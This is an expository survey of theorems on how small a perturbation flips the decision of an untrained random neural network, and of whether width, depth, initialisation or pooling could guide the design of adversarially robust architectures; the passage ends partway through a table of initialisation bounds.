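# Can the theory of untrained random networks guide the design of adversarially robust architectures?

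## Small perturbations, random networks and the question of design

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by a table of numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Before training, the weights are random, and such a random network is simple enough to analyze mathematically. Since 2020, several groups have proved theorems about how small a change to the input can reverse a random network's decision. The theorems concern the network's size, its shape and the rule for its starting weights, all of which a designer chooses before training. It is an open question whether the theorems help the designer choose a network that resists deliberate attack after training.

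### Perturbations, attacks and defences

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that changes the network's decision. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda picture that the network classifies as a wombat after some almost imperceptible noise is added. Theorists usually reduce the problem to two classes, so that the network outputs a single number f(x) whose sign is the decision. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, count an attack as successful if it reverses the sign with a change much smaller than the input itself. The flip distance is the size of the smallest change that reverses the sign.

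A small perturbation chosen to fool a classifier can succeed where large random ones usually fail. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports a test on two photographs, one of a cat and one of an aeroplane, both of which a small adversarial perturbation could push into the wrong class. Of the 2,000 large random perturbations added to each photograph, only 4.15% changed the decision for the cat and 0.2% for the aeroplane.

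The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm, written ‖x‖, is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. A change of 0.01 to each of 3,072 pixel values has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.55, whereas a change of 0.55 to one pixel value has size 0.55 under both. Montanari and Wu note that experimenters often use ℓ∞ and theorists mostly use ℓ2. Comparing a theorem with an experiment therefore requires converting between the two norms.

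The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the procedure searches for the change to a training input, of size at most ε, that most raises the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), considered the method clearly useful only for a model with enough capacity to learn to resist such changes, which makes architecture part of the problem. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, list three drawbacks: lower accuracy on unperturbed images, a need for more training data, and resistance that is high on the training set but does not carry over to the test set. According to *AT-Field* (2026), the training loss may also fail to converge.

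Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation size ε. For a two-class network and a perfect attack, it equals the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a flip distance greater than ε. Real attacks are imperfect, so measured robust accuracy can only overstate the true value. For example, early adversarial training produced networks that partly withstood single-step attacks, but Madry and colleagues then defeated the same kind of network with multi-step attacks, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) recount in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Training against the multi-step attacks gave better robustness.

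### The network and its starting weights

In a fully connected network, every unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. The input h₀ = x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden layer computes hₗ = φ(Wₗ hₗ₋₁), where Wₗ is that layer's table of weights and φ is the activation function, which acts on each unit separately. The last layer computes the output f(x) = W_L h_(L−1) without an activation. The depth L is the number of layers, and the width m is the number of units in a hidden layer. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

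Two variations matter for image classifiers. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and its width is the number of channels in a layer. A shortcut connection adds a layer's input to its output. Networks with shortcut connections are called residual, and those without them are called vanilla.

The initialisation is the rule that sets the random starting weights. The usual rules draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and they differ in the variance. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, compare three of them, for a network with d inputs, hidden layers of width m and o outputs:

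| Initialisation | First layer | Other hidden layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/d | 1/m | 1/m |
| He | 2/d | 2/m | 2/m |
| NTK (neural tangent kernel) | 2/m | 2/m | 1/o |

The factor of two comes from a calculation by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. A unit adds up n products of a weight and an incoming signal, so the variance of its sum is n·Var(w) times the mean square of the signal, where Var(w) is the variance of a weight. ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric signal to zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by n·Var(w)/2. With a weight variance of 2/n, this factor is one and the signal keeps its scale. With 1/n, the variance halves at every layer, and after twenty layers the signal has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized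 ReLU Networks* (2019) traces LeCun's rule to networks with the smooth tanh function, which is nearly linear around zero and causes no such halving.

He initialisation keeps the typical size of a single unit's signal the same from layer to layer. The NTK rule, in the version that Zhu and colleagues use, instead keeps the length of the whole vector of signals the same, however many units the layer has.

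### The flip distance of a linear function

The simplest possible network has no hidden layer. It multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = w·x. A perturbation δ changes the output by exactly w·δ. To bring the output to zero, where the sign turns over, w·δ must equal −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality w·δ can never exceed ‖w‖‖δ‖ in absolute value, hence

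‖δ‖ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

The perturbation δ = −f(x) w/‖w‖² attains this bound. It points along w, the direction in which the output changes fastest. The vector w is also the input gradient ∇f(x), the derivative of the output with respect to the input, so the flip distance of a linear function is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or d = 3,072 coordinates. If the coordinates have a typical size of one, the input has length √d, about 55. Suppose each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The output w·x is then normal with variance ‖x‖²/d = 1. The gradient is w, and its squared length is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1/3,072 each, so the gradient's length is within a per cent or two of one in almost every draw. The flip distance therefore nearly equals the absolute value of a standard normal variable, whose median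 is 0.67. A typical flip takes a change of 0.67 to an input of length 55, or 1.2% of its length. A change of 3.5% is enough in 95% of draws.

The nearest flip is rarely much closer than order ‖x‖/√d, because the output falls within 0.1 of zero in only 8% of draws and within 0.01 in fewer than 1%. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use this argument to explain why a distance of that order is essentially the smallest one can expect, even for a random linear function.

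The adversarial change can be small because the input has many coordinates. Each of the 3,072 values moves by about a hundredth of its typical size, and all the movements push the output the same way. By the same calculation, the change needed for a flip is typically 19% of the input's length when d = 12, and 0.17% for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. With random noise, most of the effects on the output cancel. A random change in 3,072 dimensions typically has only a fifty-fifth of its length along w, so it would need a length of about 37, two-thirds of the input's own, to have the same effect as an adversarial change of length 0.67.

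Changing the norm has little effect on the result. In ℓ∞, the smallest perturbation that flips the classification is |f(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 44 in this example, so the perturbation is 0.015 on coordinates of typical size one. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, find the same scaling, 1/√d of the input's size, for deep random networks and a family of norms.

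For a network with hidden layers, |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ is a first-order estimate of the flip distance. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) state in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that, for this estimate to be reliable, the gradient must change little relative to its own length within a ball around x whose radius is of the order of the estimated distance. Where the gradient changes quickly, the estimate can be too large or too small. For example, a network may have a tiny gradient at x but a steep slope just beside it, which makes the estimate large even though the nearest flip is close.

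### Why theorists study untrained networks

The linear example was easy because the weights were independent. Independence also simplifies the analysis of a deep network. Each unit adds up many independent contributions, so the sum is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, and we only need to track variances. Training removes this independence because it makes every weight depend on the data and, through the data, on all the other weights. But Montanari and Wu point out that a random network is the function a network computes at initialisation, where training starts.

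Calculations on random networks have also guided design before, by helping to make deep networks trainable. He and colleagues trained a 30-layer image classifier using their variance of 2/n, whereas training stalled completely with a variance of 1/n. Mean-field theory generalises this calculation by describing very wide random networks through the variances of their signals and gradients at each layer. With weights of variance σ²/m, each layer multiplies the mean square of the gradient by σ² times the mean square slope of the activation function. Over many layers, gradients vanish if this factor is below one and explode if it is above one. ReLU has slope one for half of its inputs and zero for the rest, so the factor equals one when σ² = 2, which is He's rule. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) tested the general theory by training networks of varying depth on two standard image collections,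 and concluded that very deep networks should be trainable if they are initialised with this factor close enough to one.

Robustness is a harder target than trainability because it is a property of the trained network. Results from He and colleagues hint at the difference. The initial variance determined whether their 30-layer network learned, but it hardly affected the accuracy of a 14-layer model that trained under either variance. The 14-layer model's final error rates were 33.82% and 33.90%, and He and colleagues saw no clear superiority in accuracy.

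How much a trained network resembles its random starting point depends on how it trains. In lazy training, the weights stay close to their starting values. A very wide network can still fit its data this way because many tiny weight changes add up to a sizeable change in the output. Its hidden layers respond to an input much as they did at the start, and the network behaves like a fixed kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using an unchanging measure of similarity. This measure is the neural tangent kernel, computed from the gradients of the output with respect to the weights. In feature learning, the weights move far enough to change what the hidden layers represent. For example, a unit that initially responded to a random pattern of pixels may come to respond to an edge. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two regimes to the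 initialisation, and say that mathematical analysis of feature learning is mainly limited to two-layer networks.

### Three conditions for an inference from theory to design

A designer who chooses between two networks based on a theorem about their untrained versions makes three assumptions, and the inference fails if any of them is false.

To guide design, the theory must distinguish between architectures. The formula behind the 1.2% in the linear example does not include width, depth or activation function, so it gives no reason to prefer one network to another. A less obvious problem is that upper bounds can rank networks wrongly. Suppose a theorem shows that the flip distance is at most 2 for network A and at most 1 for network B. The true distances could be 0.3 and 0.9, and a designer who ranked the networks by their bounds would then choose A, the less robust one.

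To guide design, the theory must compute a quantity that tracks robustness. Some theorems concern the flip distance itself, and others concern perturbation stability, the average first-order change in the output under a small random change in the input (despite the name, larger values mean less stability). Even for a linear function, doubling every weight doubles the perturbation stability but leaves the flip distance unchanged, because the output and the gradient both double.

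For the theory to guide design, training must preserve the ordering of networks by flip distance, though the distances themselves can change. If two networks start with flip distances of 0.8 and 0.5 and finish with 0.4 and 0.2, the first is still more robust, as the theory predicted. If they finish with 0.2 and 0.4, the prediction was wrong. Ordinary and adversarial training change the weights differently, so an ordering might survive one but not the other.

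### Four views

Researchers have drawn four lessons from this work. Some conclude that untrained networks are fragile whatever their architecture, based on theorems such as those of Bartlett and colleagues and of Daniely and Mehalel. Zhu and colleagues hold that width, depth and initialisation change the degree of fragility, and *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) likewise connects a network's final robustness to its starting weights and the number of training epochs. Kumano and colleagues instead use random networks to work out which architectures adversarial training can train at all. Others hold that training and data determine robustness. They draw on theorems about trained networks, such as the one by Vardi and colleagues that Montanari and Wu cite, in which the key quantity is the number of training examples relative to the input dimension.

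## The view that untrained networks are fragile whatever their architecture

Between 2020 and 2025, five papers proved versions of the same result: for any fixed nonzero input x, almost every random network in some large class reverses its decision within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d of x, just as a random linear function does. De Palma and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so even the best attack needs a perturbation of about that size. Each later paper covers networks that the earlier ones had to exclude. Together they support the view that fragility comes with random weights, and that a designer cannot remove it by changing the width, the activation function or, moderately, the depth.

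### From shrinking layers to arbitrary widths

Daniely and Schacham proved the first of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), for fully connected ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before it. The attack is gradient flow, which moves the input continuously along the gradient of the output, downhill if the output is positive and uphill if it is negative. With probability approaching one as the input dimension d grows, the decision flips after a path of length ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

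Earlier theorists attributed adversarial examples to the data. If the inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube, most of them lie close to the boundary of any classifier that gives each class a sizeable share of the space. But that argument applies to every classifier, so it can't explain why people recognise objects without suffering from adversarial perturbations. Daniely and Schacham therefore proved a theorem about the network, which holds for any fixed input, including inputs from tasks that another classifier could solve robustly.

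The proof shows that the gradient cannot become small anywhere near x. At a given input, a ReLU network computes a product of its weight matrices, except that each inactive unit deletes one column from the next matrix. If a random matrix has far more columns than rows, it still maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some fixed radius c even when only a fixed fraction of its columns remains. After t layers, the gradient therefore has length at least cᵗ, both at x and throughout a ball around it. For an input of length √d, the output is rarely larger than √(ln d), so a path of length √(ln d)/cᵗ is long enough to bring the output past zero. The proof uses randomness only to guarantee this mapping property, and a trained network whose matrices had it would be just as fragile at typical inputs.

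Few practical networks shrink at every layer. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the condition was unnecessary, and that convolutional networks had the same weakness.

Bubeck and colleagues removed the shrinking condition for networks with one hidden layer, and replaced the continuous path with a single step along the gradient. At an input of length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both of order one, so a flip needs a step of order one if the gradient stays nearly constant. For a smooth activation function, the second derivative is at most of order 1/√d in any direction, up to a logarithmic factor, so the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. The function is therefore almost linear over the distance needed for a flip, although it may be very complicated farther from the input.

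ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the argument for ReLU networks counts the hidden units that switch on or off. A displacement of length R switches a given unit with probability at most R√(2 ln d / d) + 1/d. This bound is about 7% for R = 1 and d = 3,072. With so few switches, the gradient stays nearly the same.

For ReLU networks, one perturbation direction also works for almost all inputs. Bubeck and colleagues note that the attacker can replace the gradient with the sum of all the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight, and this sum is the same for every input. Since about half of the units are active at any input, the output changes at a rate of 1/2 along this direction, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the universal perturbation must be about 1.4 times as long as a perturbation along the gradient.

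The width still had to be less than exponential in d, and for ReLU it also had to exceed d by a logarithmic factor.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. Widths may vary from layer to layer, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. The hard part was showing that the gradient is stable at every point of a ball around x at once. Proofs of this kind check a fine grid of points and then extend the conclusion to the points between them, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. But the image of the ball can have no more dimensions than the narrowest layer it has passed through. Bartlett and colleagues therefore start a new grid at each layer that is narrower than all the layers before it, and treat the layers between these bottlenecks separately.

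The theorem does not apply to networks of realistic size. For a network with ℓ hidden layers, the proof assumes that the smallest width is at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ), where d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even if C were one, a network with one hidden layer and all widths equal would fail this condition at every width from 3 to roughly 10⁷⁸⁰. The exponent was chosen for convenience in the proof, and experiments suggest that the effect appears at much smaller widths. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 networks of each size and tested each on 100 random inputs. With one hidden layer, and with width and input dimension both above 50, a gradient step of limited size flipped every decision. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, though the deeper ones needed larger widths and input dimensions before every decision flipped. These measurements are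 therefore better evidence than the theorem for networks of ordinary size.

Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width. They had found the limit puzzling because it left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust than other wide networks, even though both generalise similarly. Their theorem requires only that all widths grow without bound as d grows, however slowly or quickly. It also covers almost any continuous, non-constant activation function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial.

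### Splitting the gradient of a two-layer network

Montanari and Wu could drop the width limit because they followed the function along the single line the attacker uses, rather than trying to control the gradient on a whole ball.

Let f(x) = Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), where the sum runs over m hidden units. The coordinates of each weight vector wᵢ have variance 1/d, each output weight aᵢ has variance 1/m, and the input has length √d. The signal that enters unit i is gᵢ = wᵢ·x, a standard normal variable. The gradient is

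∇f(x) = Σ aᵢ φ′(gᵢ) wᵢ.

If the coefficients aᵢ φ′(gᵢ) were independent of the vectors wᵢ, this sum would simply be a Gaussian vector. They are not independent, because gᵢ is computed from wᵢ. However, gᵢ depends only on the component of wᵢ along x. Write wᵢ = (gᵢ/d) x + vᵢ, where vᵢ is perpendicular to x. Perpendicular components of a Gaussian vector are independent, so vᵢ is independent of gᵢ. Substituting this into the gradient gives

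∇f(x) = [ (1/d) Σ aᵢ gᵢ φ′(gᵢ) ] x + Σ aᵢ φ′(gᵢ) vᵢ.

The first term points along x. Its bracket is of order 1/d and x has length √d, so the term has length of order 1/√d. Given aᵢ and gᵢ, the second term is an exactly Gaussian vector in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to x. Its variance in each direction is (1/d) Σ aᵢ² φ′(gᵢ)², which for a wide network is close to E[φ′(g)²]/d, where E is the average over a standard normal g. Summing the variances over all these directions gives the squared length, so the length is close to √E[φ′(g)²], which is of order one. For ReLU and d = 3,072, the perpendicular part has length 0.71 and the part along x typically has length 0.009. The gradient is therefore almost entirely random noise, unrelated to the input.

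The proof must also show that a step along this gradient changes the output by the amount that the linear approximation predicts. The step depends on the same weights that process the perturbed input, so Montanari and Wu need another independence argument and apply the splitting again. Knowing x and the gradient fixes the first-layer weights in only a few directions, and in all the others they are as random as before. A step of −s∇f(x) shrinks the signal entering unit i by a negligible fraction, adds independent noise of order s/√d, and shifts the signal by about −s aᵢ φ′(gᵢ), which is of order s/√m.

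All three changes are tiny for each unit. In a network much wider than d, the shift is even smaller than the noise. But the noise has random signs, so it cancels in the output, whereas each unit's shift lowers the output by s aᵢ² φ′(gᵢ)². These contributions add up to s E[φ′(g)²], which does not vanish as the width grows.

The step has length s√E[φ′(g)²], so the distance that brings the output to zero is |f(x)|/√E[φ′(g)²]. The output itself is approximately normal with variance E[φ(g)²]. In high dimensions, the median distance to a flip along the gradient is therefore

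0.67 × √( E[φ(g)²] / E[φ′(g)²] ).

For ReLU, both averages equal one half, and the result is 0.67, exactly as for the random linear function.

The general theorem gives no explicit rate at which the attack's success probability approaches one. Montanari and Wu derive a rate for activation functions of bounded slope, but it is slow. One of the error terms is proportional to d^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4), where d is the number of input coordinates and m is the number of hidden units, so multiplying both by 16 only halves the term.

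### A proof from rotations

The proofs so far all follow the signal through the layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a shorter argument that needs almost no information about the layers after the first. The argument is easiest to follow for a fully connected network with an odd activation function (φ(−t) = −φ(t)), such as tanh.

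Rotating the input before multiplying it by the first weight matrix W gives the same result as multiplying the original input by a rotated W. If the entries of W are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, the rotated matrix has the same distribution as W. Drawing a random network and testing it at x is therefore equivalent to taking one network and testing it at a randomly rotated copy of x. The argument then depends on what fraction of these rotated copies lie close to a point that the network assigns to the opposite class.

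Next, the argument requires each decision to occur on a sizeable share of the rotated copies. A network with odd activations and no bias terms is itself odd, so f(−x) = −f(x). When d is even, turning x into −x is a rotation. Therefore, excluding rotations where the output is exactly zero, half give a positive output and half a negative one.

The last step uses concentration of measure. In high dimensions, almost every point lies very close to any set that fills half of the space. For example, on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, half of the surface lies within 1.2% of the radius from any chosen equator. Daniely uses the corresponding inequality for the group of rotations. If a set contains half of all rotated copies of x, the share of copies farther than ε from the set is at most exp(−(d − 2)ε²/(32‖x‖²)). Applying this to the positive half and to the negative half shows that nearly all copies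 are within ε of both, and therefore within ε of a point where the network makes the opposite decision.

With ε = τ‖x‖/√(d − 2), the failure probability is at most 2exp(−τ²/32). For 90% confidence, τ must be 9.8, which at d = 3,072 gives a perturbation of 18% of the input's length. The bound scales correctly with d, but it is about six times too large for the linear function, where the exact figure at the same confidence is 3%.

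The later layers may have any width and depth. Their weights need not be random, as long as they do not depend on the first layer's weights. Ordinary training violates that condition immediately, because it adjusts all the layers together. But this more general proof shows only that some nearby input flips the output. It gives no algorithm for finding that input, whereas the earlier theorems show that following the gradient is enough to find one.

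Because ReLU is not odd, a ReLU network might give nearly all rotated copies the same decision. Daniely proves that this is unlikely for any fixed depth. The proof takes a small but growing number of random copies and shows that their signals remain well separated up to the last layer. A random last layer then almost certainly gives a positive output for at least one copy and a negative output for another. It follows that each decision applies to at least a 1/log d share of the copies, which is less than half but enough for the rest of the argument.

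### What the rotation argument implies for images

For convolutional networks, Daniely applies the same rotation to the vector of d channel values at every position of the image. So d in this theorem is the number of input channels, while in the theorems for fully connected networks it is the total number of coordinates. This difference matters a great deal in practice because a colour image has only three channels.

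The theorem requires d to be even, so it does not apply when d = 3. Even if it did, the bound would be uninformative, because at 90% confidence the formula would give a perturbation of at least 5.7 times the input's length, and an odd network already reverses its decision at −x, which is only two input lengths away. The bound becomes informative only for layers with many input channels, which image classifiers usually have only in their deeper layers. It is also uninformative for the common first layer that applies 3 × 3 filters at every pixel, because neighbouring filters share pixels, and rotating the 27 values under one filter therefore changes the values under the next.

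If the first layer's patches do not overlap, all the values in a patch can be treated as channels of a single position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 has 196 patches of 768 values each, so d = 768. The bound then depends on how similar the patches are. The guaranteed perturbation at 90% confidence is 35% of the image's length if the patches are all multiples of a single patch, and about 4% if they are independent noise. A photograph whose pixel values are all positive will usually be nearer to the first case, because its patches share a large average brightness.

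Vision transformers begin with such a layer, which cuts the image into patches and multiplies each patch by the same weight matrix. Daniely's theorem covers plain stacks of layers, but its proof requires only a rotation-invariant first layer and a function that gives each of the two decisions on a fair share of inputs. Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines its patches, satisfies the second requirement because it is an odd function. It replaces each patch's signal with a weighted average of linear functions of all the signals, and the weights depend on products of pairs of signals. Reversing the sign of every signal leaves these products unchanged and reverses the averages. Shortcut connections are also odd, so a random transformer with odd activations and no position codes would be fragile by the same argument. Practical transformers add a code for each patch's position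 and use activations that are not odd, so one would have to prove separately that they balance the two decisions.

### Why the theorems cannot rank networks

A designer cannot use a theorem to choose between networks if it gives them all the same bound. In Montanari and Wu's two-layer theorem, width appears only in a factor that approaches one as the network gets wider. A designer choosing between 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units learns only that the flip distance is small in both cases. One network could still be twice as robust as the other, since the theorem does not determine the constant.

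The bound of Bartlett and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers ℓ, but much of this growth comes from the method of proof, so it does not show that deeper networks are more robust. The guaranteed perturbation is at most C^ℓ √(log(1/δ)/d) times the input's length, where δ is the allowed failure probability and C is again a constant. To derive this, they show that the output is at most of order 2^ℓ and the gradient is at least of order 2^(−ℓ), then divide the first by the second. But with the weight variance they use, each ReLU layer halves the typical squared size of both the output and the gradient, so the typical ratio of the two does not change with depth. The measurements of Bubeck and colleagues agree with this. For each depth from one to six hidden layers, the step needed for a flip and the length of the gradient were roughly constant across input dimensions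 and widths.

The input dimension is the only quantity that matters in every theorem, and the task largely determines it, though a designer can shrink the images before classifying them. For an untrained linear classifier, reducing a colour image from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 raises the typical flip distance from 0.17% to 1.2% of the input's length. An attacker who perturbs the original image also needs a change of 1.2%, provided the image is smooth enough that averaging neighbouring pixels preserves their typical size. However, shrinking removes fine detail that the trained classifier may need. It also doesn't favour any architecture, because every network that receives the smaller image gets the same benefit.

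### Networks that resist by being nearly constant

The two-layer formula above is more informative about activation functions than the theorem it comes from, because the formula includes the constant. The table below applies the formula to five activation functions in a very wide network with inputs of length √d. The table also shows how often the network gives opposite decisions for two perpendicular inputs, which measures how much the decision depends on the input.

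| Activation φ(t) | Median flip distance | Opposite decisions on two perpendicular inputs | Median flip distance without the constant part |
|---|---|---|---|
| t (linear) | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 |
| tanh(t) | 0.62 | 50% | 0.62 |
| max(t, 0) (ReLU) | 0.67 | 40% | 0.56 |
| max(t + 1, 0) | 1.02 | 29% | 0.64 |
| max(t + 3, 0) | 2.13 | 14% | 0.67 |

Adding 3 to the input of every ReLU unit triples the flip distance, but only because it moves the output far from zero for nearly every input. The units then respond strongly to all inputs, and about 90% of the output's variance comes from a term that is the same for every input and depends only on the random output weights. Subtracting this term makes the two decisions equally common again and removes the advantage, as the last column shows.

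This trade-off also applies to every other activation function. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the variance of φ(g) never exceeds the average of φ′(g)². Without the constant part, the median flip distance in a wide two-layer network is therefore at most 0.67, the value for a linear function.

Montanari and Wu give an even simpler case, the shifted ReLU max(t − 1, 0) with an input much shorter than √d. If the input is, say, a tenth of that length, the signals entering the hidden units have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a unit exceeds the threshold of 1 only in a ten-sigma event. Practically every unit is off, and the output stays at zero under small perturbations, so the network is stable but can't classify anything. Plain ReLU has no such dependence on scale, because doubling its input doubles its output.

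Great depth has a similar effect on ReLU networks. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 0.9, a sufficiently deep random ReLU network computes almost the same output for all inputs of the same length. The relative difference between any two of these outputs is at most of order √(log d / d), so no perturbation that preserves the input's length can change the output's sign. Rescaling the input doesn't change the sign either, so the network makes the same decision for every nonzero input.

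The mechanism is a gradual loss of angle. Suppose that two inputs form an angle θ. After a wide random ReLU layer, the cosine of the angle between their signals is

sin θ/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ,

which is greater than cos θ for every angle above zero. Perpendicular inputs are 71° apart after one layer, 29° after ten and about 5° after a hundred. The last layer takes a random weighted sum of the signals, and two signals at angle θ receive opposite signs with probability θ/180°. The chance that two perpendicular inputs get different decisions therefore falls from 40% with one hidden layer to 16% with ten and about 3% with a hundred. This drift does not yet make the network robust. An attacker searches for the worst point nearby, and that point can change the decision even when nearly all unrelated inputs share it.

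The proof that flips disappear requires at least d³ hidden layers, which is about 29 billion for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity declines between fixed depth and d³ layers.

Montanari and Wu point out that the near-constant network is a special case because it is unbalanced, giving every input the same decision. If each decision covers a fixed share of a high-dimensional sphere, then most points on it are close to a point with the opposite decision, whatever the network's depth. Depth may still change how easily an attacker finds that point. Deeper random functions are rougher, so a single gradient step is more likely to miss, and Montanari and Wu do not know whether such steps still succeed on very deep balanced networks. Networks with odd activations are automatically balanced. When they are also fully connected, Daniely's theorem guarantees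 a nearby point with the opposite decision at every depth, including depths at which a ReLU network would have become constant.

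## The view that width, depth and initialisation change the degree of fragility

Even if every random network is fragile, some may be less fragile than others. For d = 3,072, ‖x‖/√d is 1.8% of the input's length, and the theorems would allow a typical flip distance of half that or three times that, a difference that would matter to a designer. De Palma and colleagues prove a minimum flip distance that depends on how much the network shrinks the image. Zhu and colleagues bound the average effect of a small perturbation with a formula that contains width, depth and initialisation.

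### A minimum flip distance that depends on pooling

De Palma and colleagues study random ReLU networks in the limit of infinite width. In this limit the output f is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Their mean is zero, so the distribution of f depends only on the covariance K(x, y) = E[f(x)f(y)], which the architecture determines.

The proof compares the size of the output with the speed at which it changes. The output at x has a standard deviation of at least C‖x‖, and the difference between the outputs at x and y has a standard deviation of at most MC‖x − y‖, where C and M depend on the network. A given point y is therefore unlikely to have the opposite decision unless M‖x − y‖ is comparable to ‖x‖. An attacker can search a whole ball of points, so the proof must also bound the largest change over the ball. For a ball in the ℓ1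 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, the search gains the attacker only logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − q, the decision is the same throughout an ℓ1 ball of radius

r = q√π ‖x‖ / (M · (12√(ln 4d) + 8 ln d √(ln 2d) + 2√π)).

A perturbation's ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times its ℓ2 norm, so the output is guaranteed not to flip only for perturbations with ℓ2 norm below r/√d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this threshold is 1/M times the ‖x‖/√d in the upper bounds.

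The constant C cancels, so the guarantee does not depend on the variances of the weights and biases. It is also the same for every depth and filter size, with or without shortcut connections. The architecture enters only through

1/M = √(pixels before flattening / pixels in the input),

where flattening is the step that turns the remaining image-shaped signal into a single list for the last layers. A network usually loses pixels through pooling, which adds up or averages the signals at neighbouring positions. An input of 32 by 32 has 1,024 pixels. If the signal still has 8 by 8 positions before flattening, the factor is √(64/1,024) = 1/4. If the network pools everything into one position, the factor is √(1/1,024) = 1/32. The first network's guarantee is eight times as large.

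De Palma and colleagues expect refinements of their technique to allow a systematic study of how model choice affects robustness. They add that extending it to trained networks would make possible the first thorough theory of architecture and robustness. Their guarantee is the clearest example so far of a theorem about flip distance that distinguishes between two architectures.

The guarantee is too loose to show that the architectures differ. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with coordinates of typical size one, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance is 0.0039 when M = 1 and q = 0.5. The random linear function, to which the same theorem applies with M = 1, has a median flip distance of 0.67, about 175 times as large. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is not sharp. An eightfold difference between two guarantees could easily disappear or reverse in the true distances.

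Much of the pooling factor comes from the method of proof. Suppose pooling sums the signals at B positions. The proof allows for changes at all B positions that reinforce each other, so that the change in the sum grows in proportion to B. It also allows for the signals themselves to be uncorrelated, so that their sum grows only as √B. Pooling therefore weakens the guarantee by a factor of √B. But ReLU outputs are never negative, which makes the signals at different positions correlated. After two ReLU layers, the correlation between any two positions is at least 1/π if the signals have similar strength everywhere. The sum then grows at least as fast as B/√π, and pooling weakens the guarantee by a factor of at most √π, or 1.8, however many positions it combines. By this calculation, pooling an 8 by 8 signal into one position weakens the guarantee by a factor of at most 1.8 instead of 8.

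The experiments of De Palma and colleagues do not settle the matter, because they varied the input dimension within each architecture and did not check whether the flip distances of different architectures followed M. De Palma and colleagues attacked four kinds of untrained network (residual, fully connected, and convolutional with and without pooling), using 200 random networks and 10 random inputs per network at each input dimension. The median flip distances followed the predicted scaling from about 100 input coordinates upwards, and training left their order of magnitude unchanged.

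### Perturbation stability and its bound

Zhu and colleagues analyse fully connected ReLU networks of finite width, and replace the flip distance with perturbation stability. For a perturbation radius ε, they define it as

P(f, ε) = E‖∇f(x)·(x̂ − x)‖,

where x̂ is a uniformly random point in the ball of radius ε around x. The average runs over the inputs, the random points and the random weights.

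Let the network have d inputs, o outputs, width m and L layers of weights. Let β₁, β and β_L be the standard deviations of the starting weights in the first, middle and last layers, and let γ = β√(m/2). For inputs of length one and lazy training, the theorem of Zhu and colleagues bounds P(f, ε)/ε, up to a constant factor, by

( L^(3/2) m β₁β_L e^(−m/L³) + √(mo) β₁β_L ) γ^(L−2).

The term with √(mo) describes the untrained network. To derive it, follow a small perturbation through the layers. Each middle layer multiplies its mean squared length by mβ², and ReLU halves the result, so the combined factor is mβ²/2 = γ². This factor is one under He and NTK initialisation and one half under LeCun initialisation. The term with the exponential describes training, and bounds how far the gradient moves from its starting value. Inserting the three rules gives these bounds:

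| Initialisation | Bound on P(f, ε)/ε, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| LeCun | ( √(L³m/d) e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ) · 2^(−(L−2)/2) |
| He | √(L³m/d) e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
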